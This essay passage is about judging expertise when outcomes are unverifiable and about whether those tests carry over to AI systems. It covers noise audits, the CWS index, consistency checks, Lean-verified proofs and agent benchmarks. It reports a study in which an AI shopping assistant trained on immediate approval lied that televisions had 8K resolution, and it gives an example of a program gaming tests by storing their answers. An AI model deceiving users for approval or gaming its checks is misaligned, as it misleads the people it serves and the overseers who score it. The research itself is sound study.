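Driverless cars have already made such shared errors. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into the same closed work zone on a California freeway, according to Sataua. Understanding AI describes a larger failure in Wuhan, China, in April, when Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over the city, some of them on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. Apollo Go had reported more than 118 million driverless miles two months earlier.

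Days of operation are a better unit than miles for estimating the risk of a general shutdown like the one in Wuhan. If a fleet has operated for 1,000 days without a general shutdown, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three per 1,000 days, or about one a year. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles but would not lower this bound, because the fleet would still have operated for only 1,000 days.

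### Whether a new version inherits the old one's record

Surgeons usually change slowly enough that last year's results are some evidence of how they will perform this year, but a software update can change how an AI system behaves overnight. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from its accumulated miles.

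Waymo combines the miles from all versions because dividing them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It also points out, correctly, that most of the miles are recent. Understanding AI gives a total of 127 million miles in September 2025, so more than half of the 271 million came in the next nine months. Waymo also assesses each new version with separate tests before release, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process.

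A serious problem could show up in the record sooner than a minor one. In the first half of 2026 the fleet drove about 17 million miles a month. If a new version doubled the current rate of injury crashes, the company would need about 12 million miles, or three weeks of driving, to detect the increase by the usual standard. If the new version raised the rate by only 20%, the company would need about 250 million miles, nearly as many as the fleet has ever driven. By then it would probably have released several newer versions.

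Waymo's freeway service illustrates why an update shouldn't be assumed to have fixed a fault. After cars entered construction zones in May 2026, the company paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed service from late July. Sataua reports that the cars kept entering active construction zones, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November. The 82% reduction in injury crashes covers only surface streets, so it could not have shown whether the cars were safe on freeways.

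An AI system is easier to test than a person in one respect, because a developer can run the old and new versions on exactly the same cases. Only the cases on which they disagree can show which is better. If exactly one version is right in each of those cases, and the new one is right 60% of the time, about 150 disagreements are enough to show that it has improved. The developer must also check that the answers were not in the new version's training data, since the test may have become public after the old version's training ended.

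## Judging expertise when outcomes never arrive

The executive who buys companies has too few outcomes to prove her skill. A magistrate who sentences burglars may have none, because no later event reveals how many years a burglar deserved. Teachers who grade essays and critics who review films face much the same problem. A forecast of the climate in 2150 can eventually be checked, but too late for anyone who has to decide now whether to believe it.

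People still have to choose whom to trust with such judgments. Without a scored record, they can ask whether colleagues respect the judge, whether other experts agree with her, whether she judges the same case the same way twice, and whether she reasons well. Researchers have tested these substitutes on tasks with known answers to estimate how well they might identify good judges when the answers are unknown.

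### Reputation and agreement

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) reports on six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, attended by 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, quarantine and related fields. The participants introduced themselves briefly, in some workshops for only about a minute each, then privately rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well each would answer questions about the topic of the meeting. Each group answered five to ten factual questions, based on sources such as unpublished experimental results, then discussed their answers and tried again.

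The specialists agreed closely about who the experts were. Their ratings of themselves correlated between 0.68 and 0.94 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But these ratings predicted accuracy poorly. In the six workshops, the correlation between reputation and accuracy ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it. None of these correlations with accuracy was statistically significant.

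The workshops were too small to detect a modest link, because a correlation in a group of 20 has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. The average correlation over the six was about 0.2 in favour of the people with better reputations, which suggests that reputation still carries a little information, though far less than the specialists expected.

Burgman and colleagues also found that a group's average answer was usually at least as accurate as that of its most respected member. The comparison somewhat favors the group, because they averaged the group's answers after discussion but used the respected member's answers from before it, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop. Still, the finding supports asking several experts rather than the most eminent one.

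Agreement among experts can be a good substitute for the right answer when most of them are competent. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) reports on 20 students who did sums and multiplications in their heads and 12 experienced golfers who putted a ball towards a mark on a mat. The researchers ranked the participants by accuracy, then by how close they came to the group's average response. The two rankings correlated at 0.70 for the students and 0.89 for the golfers.

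But people can agree on a wrong answer without copying one another. If everyone estimates 48 × 47 by rounding both numbers to 50, they will all answer 2,500, but the correct answer is 2,256. A researcher who couldn't check the answer would see perfect agreement among independent judges.

Disagreement between experts is easier to interpret than agreement. If two doctors examine the same 100 patients for a disease and disagree about 30 of them, one doctor must be wrong in each of those 30 cases. Together they have made at least 30 errors in 200 judgments, an average error rate of at least 15%. An outsider can work this out without knowing which patients are ill. If the doctors agree about all 100, their error rate could be anything from zero to 100%.

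### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

A bathroom scale is useless if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it, and equally useless if it shows 70 kilograms for everybody. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, applied the same reasoning to people. They argued that an expert must discriminate, which here means giving different responses to different cases, and must also be consistent, giving similar responses to similar cases. (Discrimination in this sense requires only that the judge's responses differ, whereas a forecaster's discrimination also depends on what happened.) Either is easy to achieve alone. A judge who gives every case a 5 is perfectly consistent, and one who picks numbers out of a hat gives plenty of different responses. Their measure, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau or CWS index, therefore divides one by the other:

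CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

To calculate it, a researcher has a judge rate several cases at least twice each. Discrimination is the variance between cases, and inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case. With k cases, each rated r times, the formula is:

CWS = [r·Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (k − 1)] / [ΣΣ(xᵢⱼ − mᵢ)² / (k(r − 1))]

Here xᵢⱼ is the judge's rating of case i on occasion j, mᵢ is her average rating of that case, and m is her average over all the cases.

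For example, a doctor might rate how urgently three patients need treatment, on a scale from 0 to 10, and rate them again a month later. If she gives the first patient 2 and then 4, the second 5 both times, and the third 8 and then 6, her averages for them are 3, 5 and 7, and her overall average is 5. The squared distances of the three averages from 5 are 4, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. Multiplying by the two ratings per patient and dividing by k − 1, which is also 2, gives a discrimination of 8. Four of her six ratings are one point away from her average for that patient, so their squared distances add up to 4, and dividing by 3 gives an inconsistency of 1.33. Her index is 8 / 1.33, or 6.

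| Judge | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doctor | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 8, 6 | 8 | 1.33 | 6 |
| Erratic doctor | 2, 6 | 7, 3 | 4, 8 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Astrologer | 9, 9 | 1, 2 | 5, 5 | 28.2 | 0.17 | 169 |

Over many cases, a judge who rated at random would score about 1. The erratic doctor's ratings are therefore no evidence that she can tell these patients apart. The astrologer, who rates the patients by their dates of birth, gets by far the best score.

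Weiss and Shanteau described a high score on the index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. They warned that a judge can get a high score by responding consistently to an irrelevant feature.

Researchers have used the index on several professions that lack a clear standard of success. Weiss and colleagues describe a study by Williams, Haslam and Weiss of people who assess workers with pain in their arms, hands or shoulders and judge their level of risk. Professional ergonomists, who have specialised training in how work affects the body, scored higher than ergonomics students and members of other professions who regularly make the same judgments. The ergonomists evidently distinguished between workers more reliably, but the index cannot show whether the workers they rated as high-risk were really the ones in danger.

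The index has also detected progress that cruder measures missed. In simulated air traffic control, trainees' scores kept rising after the number of accidents had stopped falling, and dropped when the researchers added more planes. But the index depends on somebody knowing the work well enough to choose the right response to analyse. Here, the researchers eventually settled on how long planes took to cross a sector of airspace.

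Weiss and colleagues could test the index directly on the students and golfers, whose accuracy was known. They calculated the golfers' index only from how far each ball travelled, without using the target's position. The golfers' ranking on the index still correlated 0.68 with their ranking by accuracy. For the students, the correlation was 0.46. The group average did better than the index in both experiments, but the index can assess one person alone.

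These results probably make the index look better than it is. Every golfer could see the mark and was trying to reach it, and every student knew what multiplication is, so the participants differed mainly in how consistently they carried out a task they all understood. In a field like astrology, where the practitioners may all be using irrelevant information, there is no reason to expect similar correlations.

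A judge who recognises a repeated case may give her earlier answer again, which makes her look more consistent than she is. An expert can also look less consistent than she is, because two cases that look identical to a researcher may differ in ways that matter to her. Robinson, Shalin and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, watched emergency physicians at work and found that fully qualified doctors, unlike trainees, adapted to the circumstances when setting goals for patients and checking what they were unsure of. An observer who treated all patients with the same complaint as repeats of one case could have mistaken this flexibility for inconsistency, though the study does not show that it helped the patients. Robinson and colleagues object that Weiss and Shanteau's method has no theory of when two real cases are similar enough to count as the same.

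### Noise audits

The CWS index compares a judge with herself, but in organisations a customer's treatment often depends on which employee happens to handle the file. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein examined this problem in *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same, and "bias" to mean the average error. If every member of a family underestimates how long it will take to redo the kitchen, their average underestimate is bias, and the spread of their guesses is noise.

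To measure noise, an organisation can run a noise audit, in which many employees judge the same cases without consulting one another. Two of the book's authors did this at an insurance company. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference between underwriters' prices for identical policies was 55%. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, it was 43%. A 55% difference means, for example, that one underwriter would charge $7,250 and another $12,750 for a policy they price at $10,000 on average. Asked how much variation they would expect among experts, 828 executives from various industries gave a median answer of 10%.

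Sibony gives another example in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*. An investment firm invented a company, complete with accounts, and asked all its analysts to value it. The analysts were supposed to use the same methods, but any two valuations differed by 44% on average. Because the company was invented, its value could never be checked against a sale.

*Noise* calls judgments of this kind unverifiable. One can measure the error in a verifiable judgment, such as a forecast of next year's profits, by comparing it with the outcome. Judgments about fictitious cases are unverifiable, and so are long-term forecasts, at least for people who have to use them before the outcome is known. (Tetlock's 25-year forecasts were unverifiable in this sense in 1998 and verifiable by 2022.) Noise can be measured in either case because, as the book explains, "We do not need to know a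 true value" (quoted in Hai-Jew, 2023, *Book review*).

Noise matters even when the truth is unknown because of a simple equation, which averages the squared errors over many judgments:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the judgments. If the prices that underwriters set for one policy have a standard deviation of $2,000, their typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is at least $2,000, whatever the right price is. It could be much larger, because the prices may also be biased, which the audit doesn't measure.

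For the same reason, an organisation can remove noise and end up with worse judgments. Suppose the right price for a policy is $10,000 and the underwriters' prices average $10,000 with a standard deviation of $2,000. If the company then orders everyone to charge $13,000, a second audit would find no noise, but the typical error would have risen from $2,000 to $3,000. The equation also has no clear meaning when a judgment has no true value even in principle, which may be the case for criminal sentences. An audit of sentencing can still show that different judges would give different sentences to two defendants with the same record, which is unfair whatever the right sentence is.

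When nobody can verify a judgment, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend evaluating the process behind it instead of its outcome. For example, an employer might want interviewers to score each candidate separately before they discuss them. Evaluating the process is sensible if someone has tested it elsewhere. A doctor who follows a procedure that has worked in large trials deserves some trust even if she never learns what happened to her own patients.

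Without such a test, good reasoning is hard to recognise. Weiss and colleagues checked whether the students' answers followed the pattern that real addition or multiplication would produce, even if the numbers were wrong. Most students' answers did, but how closely they fitted the pattern had essentially no relation to how accurate they were. Students could reason in the right way and still be much less accurate than others who did the same.

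### What the astrologer can and cannot fake

Larrick and Feiler's astrologer reasons consistently and eloquently but can't predict events. He can also pass the other tests. If he reads charts by fixed rules, he will give different clients different forecasts and the same client the same forecast twice. If his colleagues learned the same rules, they will agree with him, and a noise audit of their guild would find little noise. They may also recognize him as an expert by electing him president of the guild. Combining these results doesn't help show that he can predict anything, because they all come from his mastery of a shared system that may have no connection with events.

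What can be learned from the CWS index is therefore an upper limit. When a judge rates each case twice and her errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between her ratings and the truth cannot be higher than about:

√[(CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1)]

The steady doctor's index of 6 gives a limit of 0.85. An index of 2 would give 0.58, and an index of 1 gives zero. Three patients are far too few for a real estimate. The astrologer's limit is 0.99, so he could be almost perfectly accurate or not accurate at all.

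Consistency is therefore necessary for expertise, but it shows only that a judge might be good. If a magistrate's sentences for the same case vary as much as her sentences for different cases, she is not responding to the facts, and this disqualifies her as an expert whatever the right sentences turn out to be.

Inconsistency disqualifies experts only to a degree. Goldberg's clinical psychologists were so inconsistent that formulas copying their judgments were more accurate than they were, but their average rating still showed real knowledge. A moderately inconsistent expert may be worth consulting several times, or together with others.

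### Looking for contradictions in an AI system's answers

Repeating a question is a poor test of a machine. A fixed formula always gives the same answer to the same figures, and a language model will do nearly the same if its developer turns off the randomness in how it picks words. The model's CWS index could therefore be enormous regardless of what it had learned. A tester has to change the question in a way that should not change the answer, or should change it only in a known direction.

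In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr (2023) proposed checking whether an AI system's answers are consistent with one another. They designed the method for systems that outperform people, where human experts can't supply the right answers. A chess engine they tested gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules of the game. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, forecast that sports records would get better and then worse again, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to his record. In each case at least one answer had to be wrong, and the researchers could know this without knowing who would win the game, what the record would be or whether the defendant deserved bail.

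The chess engine played far better than any human despite contradicting itself. A contradiction therefore proves that a system is fallible, but not that it is worse than the person it might replace. To compare the two, one would have to run the same checks on people. The foxes in Tetlock's study would have failed them, because their probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to about 2 instead of 1.

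Paleka, Tramèr and colleagues developed the method for forecasting in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They measure how bad a contradiction is by how much money a trader could be guaranteed to make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. If the model bets at those odds, a trader can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the first candidate wins and the other paying a dollar if the second does. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so he gains at least 20 cents whoever wins.

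The researchers automatically generated sets of logically related questions, put them to several AI forecasters, and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. This is encouraging because consistency can be tested in minutes, without waiting until 2028 to score forecasts about events that year.

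However, more capable models are probably better at both logic and forecasting, which may explain the correlation. If so, the correlation could weaken once developers trained their models to pass the consistency checks. A model that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would give consistent probabilities for an event happening and not happening, but its answers would give no information about which was more likely. Developers could also adjust a model's answers afterward to remove contradictions. An astrologer could likewise learn the rules of probability and avoid contradictions without predicting any better.

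### Are philosophers' intuitions expert?

Philosophy may be the hardest case, because it is unclear what would count as an outcome. Philosophers often test a theory against a judgment about an imaginary case. In a well-known example, a man drives through a district where the locals have put up realistic barn fronts with nothing behind them. By luck, he looks at the only real barn and correctly believes it is a barn. Many philosophers have thought that he doesn't know it is a barn, and have rejected theories of knowledge that imply he does, but nobody can check whether they were right.

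Experimental philosophers, who put such cases to ordinary people in surveys, have found that the answers can vary with factors that should be irrelevant. A common reply, the "expertise defence", is that most of these surveys tested people without philosophical training, and that trained philosophers' judgments are more reliable. Rini's *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* discusses how supporters of this defence argue by analogy. They say that the public's mistaken ideas about how objects move are no reason to doubt physics, so untrained people's answers to these surveys are no reason to doubt philosophy.

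Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, used the research on expertise to question this defence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The defence depends on an empirical claim, that philosophical training protects people's judgments about cases from the irrelevant influences found in the surveys.
2. Training and experience do not produce skill in every field, and people are bad at guessing where they do. Such a claim therefore needs evidence.
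3. Skill usually develops where people get plentiful, clear feedback, which philosophers rarely get on their verdicts about imaginary cases.
4. Philosophers might still have an advantage through better-organised concepts, through mastery of established theories, or through practice at thinking about hypothetical situations. But there is no good evidence that any of these gives the protection required.
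5. So there is no good reason, as yet, to accept the claim.

The conclusion is only that nobody has shown philosophers' intuitions to be better, not that they are bad. The third premise also reveals the weak point in the analogy with physics, since physicists have had centuries of experiments to correct their intuitions, while philosophers have mostly relied on one another's intuitions.

The best reply is that the burden of proof lies with the critics. Everyone accepts that philosophical training improves some abilities, such as following the details of a complicated argument and noticing which of them matter. Judging an imaginary case uses the same abilities. On this view, critics have no more reason to distrust philosophers' verdicts on imaginary cases than the rest of their work, unless they can show that training helps less with these cases than with other philosophical work.

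This is some reason not to infer from surveys of undergraduates that philosophers' intuitions are unreliable. It is less convincing as evidence that their intuitions are reliable, because in philosophy, as in auditing, skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another. A philosopher gets feedback on her arguments when a colleague finds a gap in one, but when a colleague doesn't share her intuition about the barn case, his only evidence against it is his own intuition.

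Testing philosophers directly can settle part of the dispute. Horvath (2016) argued that a direct case for the defence would have to show that experts' intuitions differ from lay people's, are better, and agree with what the discipline accepts. His experiments with a co-author found some signs that specialists in the theory of knowledge do have better intuitions. But in cases like that of the barns, the specialists tended to say that the person did know, apparently contrary to the discipline's supposed consensus.

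In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments (guest post)*, researchers describe a later experiment in which they tested moral philosophers and lay people on five scenarios. Each was designed to reveal a known bias, such as choosing differently when the same outcomes are framed as gains or as losses. By a fairly lenient statistical standard, the lay people were biased in four scenarios and the philosophers in three. A difference of one scenario is little evidence that philosophers have an advantage, and their bias in the other three is hard to reconcile with the idea that training gives general protection. Like the consistency checks on AI, the test can show when philosophers give different answers to essentially the same question, but a philosopher who passed it could still be consistently wrong.

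Egler and Ross (2018) think the dispute has been too general, since philosophers do many things and may be expert at some of them. They argue for examining one kind of expertise at a time, and believe that experimental results already support the defence in one case.

Another option is to rely less on anyone's expertise. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, concludes that philosophers should argue for their judgments about cases. A philosopher who thinks the driver lacks knowledge might argue that he was right only by luck, and that being right by luck is never knowledge. Readers can then examine that principle without first deciding how good her intuitions are. But they will probably test it by looking for a case in which someone knows something by luck, and they will need an intuition to recognise one.

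## Whether the criteria carry over from people to AI systems

Kahneman and Klein wrote about people, but their test of intuition could apply to anything that learns from examples. Someone who wanted to extend it to AI might argue as follows:

1. Intuition becomes skilled only through practice, with good feedback, in a regular environment.
2. An AI system's judgments resemble intuitions. They come from patterns in a vast number of past cases, and nobody can fully list the cues behind them.
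3. So an AI system's judgments deserve trust only on tasks where the system has had such practice.

If this were right, a hospital or a bank could decide what to hand over by studying how a system learned. Both premises are partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because people can sometimes check an answer without trusting whoever produced it. A child who guesses that 8,051 is 83 times 97 may have no skill at finding factors, but anyone can confirm her answer by multiplying.

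### How a language model gets feedback

The regularity criterion applies to machines almost unchanged. A machine can combine more cues than a loan officer can, but it still needs cues that are stably related to outcomes. The opportunity to learn is harder to compare, because developers train language models on several kinds of feedback that differ greatly in quality.

A language model first learns to predict human text. It is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next, and training then adjusts the model using the actual next word. This feedback is immediate, exact and plentiful, so the environment is about as kind as possible for learning to predict text. But users want true answers, and what people write is not always true. A model trained only on medical books from 1750 would recommend bloodletting, because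 it would have learned to predict very well what doctors of the time wrote about it.

Text also records other people's experience, so a model can learn from reports of clinical trials without treating anyone, much as medical students do. The first premise is therefore too strong if it means a judge must have practised on her own cases.

Developers then usually train the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the second. This feedback is also quick and plentiful, but it measures whether an answer pleases someone who has just read it.

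The best feedback comes from problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct answers. For programming, the computer runs the code against a set of tests. These conditions resemble those of the video game that Larrick and Feiler use as their ideal. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, credits such training with the gains in coding and mathematics. Developers find this training harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

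A model can also learn the wrong thing from automatic checks. Suppose a developer trains a model to write sorting programs and tests every program on the same three lists. A program that only stores the three sorted answers will pass, and the model will get the same reward for it as for a program that can sort any list.

Language models also differ from people in that they ordinarily don't learn from the work they do. If a doctor tells a model that its diagnosis was wrong, the correction will help later patients only if somebody saves it, either in notes the model can consult or in data for further training. A hospital with prompt, accurate feedback may therefore be a kind environment for its nurses even if its AI system learns nothing from that feedback.

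### What happens when approval comes before the outcome

A customer can be happy with advice until the product arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied how this affects a learner by training small language models to advise shoppers. A shopper might, for example, want a television with 8K resolution. The model could see the features of all three televisions on offer, but the shopper had to ask about them.

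In ordinary training, a judge rated the assistant as soon as the conversation ended. In the alternative, which Liang and colleagues call hindsight simulation, the judge learned how the purchase would turn out before rating the assistant. A larger language model played the shopper and the judge and simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that lacked the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 scored 0.8. With immediate ratings, the judge's satisfaction rose steadily during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one conversation, the assistant claimed that two of the televisions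 had 8K resolution when none did, while an assistant trained with hindsight told the truth.

The researchers then tested both types of assistant on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
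| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have thought the two assistants equally good. Like the typhoid physician, the first assistant produced the evidence of its own success. Its false claims made shoppers expect good results, and they rated it on those expectations.

Hogarth and colleagues suggest using the learning environment to find the source of an error. An error in a kind environment is the judge's fault, whereas the task can explain an error in a wicked one. Here the evidence suggests that the task was the source, since the same model became much more truthful when it got better feedback.

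Simulated outcomes helped even though a simulation can be wrong. Liang and colleagues explain that its errors do not depend on what the assistant told the shopper. If the simulator wrongly assumes that 8K televisions often break, all of them will seem worse than they are, but the assistant cannot raise its score by lying about one of them. It can raise immediate ratings by lying, because a lie changes what the shopper expects.

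The models were small and are now several generations old, and each shopper had one simple requirement. Commercial assistants may learn from a better mixture of feedback. The experiment is still good evidence that plentiful approval can mislead a learner, because real people regretted their purchases much more often with one assistant than with the other. The remedy would be harder to apply to advice about changing careers, because nobody can simulate the next ten years of a person's life as reliably as whether a television meets a shopper's requirement.

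### Are an AI system's answers intuitions?

The second premise fits a model that gives an immediate verdict on a photograph or a job application. It fits less well when a system works through a problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, language models that could search the web and write and run programs, on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A typical problem would have taken a world expert about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46.

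One of the problems required an agent to find a paper about a five-dimensional spacetime, adapt its equations to four dimensions, write a program to solve them, and work out the answer from the results. A physicist who did this would not call her answer an intuition. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuitive judgments, which come from recognition, so they don't directly apply to calculated answers.

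The agents' mistakes suggest that recognition still mattered. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On a different problem, Opus used starting data from a related paper instead of the data the problem specified. It did not make this mistake when Chandra and colleagues turned off web search. In each case the agent seems to have solved a familiar problem instead of the one it was given, much as people asked to predict Julie's grades rated her early reading instead.

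A long calculation can therefore depend on a quick early judgment about what kind of problem it is, and the second premise is true of that judgment. But a reader can examine the steps of a calculation, and may be able to see an error in choosing the formula where they could not see a mistaken hunch about a job candidate.

### Checking the answer instead of the judge

Many problems are hard to solve but easy to check, like the word puzzle whose answer is "sky". Researchers on expertise have given such problems little attention, probably because they mostly study diagnoses, forecasts and choices, which nobody can verify just by examining them. Shanteau's table lists the availability of objective analysis as something that helps experts perform well, but it can also make their expertise unnecessary to the person who uses the answer.

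Mathematical proof is the clearest case. A proof can be checked without waiting for a later outcome, and a correct one is equally good whether a genius, a student or a machine found it. In practice, checking has been difficult because proofs are long and few people can follow them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result she relies on.

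In Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013, a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof as code, and a computer checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that a small program called the kernel does the checking. People have to trust the kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI used an internal model to produce 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on the same construction.

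None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, because the withdrawals came from one error and more than half of the papers had no code anyway. A better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign if somebody had written the faulty argument in Lean.

A reader must still make sure that the computer has checked the right theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a plausible Lean version that doesn't exclude zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this version as a properly written statement, although it would never accept a proof of it.

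A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no such n would exist. The statement would be true only because it covered no cases, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result in the paper. Someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

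Reading the statement can also take much work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the mathematician who writes Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant ones carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable, because a list with a wrongly defined group would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

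Running the check may require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the same mathematician's machine ran out of memory checking it. He completed the check after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. This is a small burden compared with the years that outsiders might need to judge a mathematician by her record.

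Outside mathematics, people can usually check only part of an answer by inspecting it. A lawyer can confirm that every case in an AI-written brief exists and contains the quoted words, but she cannot tell from reading the brief whether the court will accept its argument. A banker can check the arithmetic in a valuation without learning whether the company will prosper.

### When the answer key is wrong

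Physics calculations are easier to check than forecasts, but they seldom come with anything like a Lean proof. Chandra and colleagues compared the agents' final answers with solutions from the experts who had supplied the problems. At first they marked Astra wrong on several problems besides the one it finally failed. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions to those other problems. After the experts corrected the errors, Astra's answers to all of them proved right.

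An answer key that contains errors makes an excellent system look worse than it is. If four of the 50 original solutions were wrong, a system that made no mistakes would have scored 46, while one that repeated only the experts' mistakes would have scored 50. The problem grows as systems improve. A few errors in the key make little difference to the score of a student who gets a third of an exam wrong, but they may account for most of the apparent mistakes of a system that is nearly always right.

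The corrections could also have missed some errors. Chandra and colleagues rechecked experts' solutions because Astra's answers differed. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the solution. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

The result is still impressive, because each problem required a number, or a list of numbers, that an agent could hardly have guessed, and an expert changing her mind after rechecking her work is much better evidence than a vote between her and the machine. By the same reasoning as for the surgeon, one failure in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The 50 problems were also adaptations of known methods, which Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, so the score applies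 to calculation rather than to physics as a whole.

### How far skill spreads to work that is hard to score

If models learn best from checked answers, their value on other tasks depends on how well the skill transfers. Hogarth and colleagues compare their two settings with Edward Thorndike's 1903 theory of learning, in which a skill transfers to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share "identical elements". On this view, training in mathematics and programming should help with physics calculations, which use both, but help less with deciding which calculation is worth doing.

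Honesty learned on one task can also carry over slightly to others. Liang and colleagues trained their assistants only on shopping, then gave them general tests of whether a model makes things up. The original model averaged 0.44, where higher is better. Training on immediate ratings resulted in an average of 0.43, and training with hindsight resulted in 0.50. The gain is modest, but questions about other subjects have little in common with shopping except that the model can tell the truth or invent an answer.

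METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared models with people on both kinds of work. It measures each model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

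Results are weaker for work that is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so these failures are a poor guide to what the next models will be unable to do.

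Chandra and colleagues, who are physicists, have noticed a similar gap. In their experience, agents that propose new problems concentrate on details that a physicist might find dull, and are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with a simpler one that is still interesting. The physicists could not measure these impressions, and accept that other researchers may have had different experiences.

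Missing feedback can explain such results in two ways. A model may be bad at choosing research problems because it never got a clear reward for choosing well. Or people may not recognise a good choice, because it can take years to learn whether a line of research was worthwhile. The second explanation is less convincing for METR's tests, because the researchers who rejected them design such tests for a living and would have used them themselves.

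Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may account for some of this difference, since Naam based it on models' scores on a separate index. But a gap that large suggests that a model can do long, well-specified tasks and still struggle with much shorter ones when the goal is vague or the information it needs is spread among colleagues.

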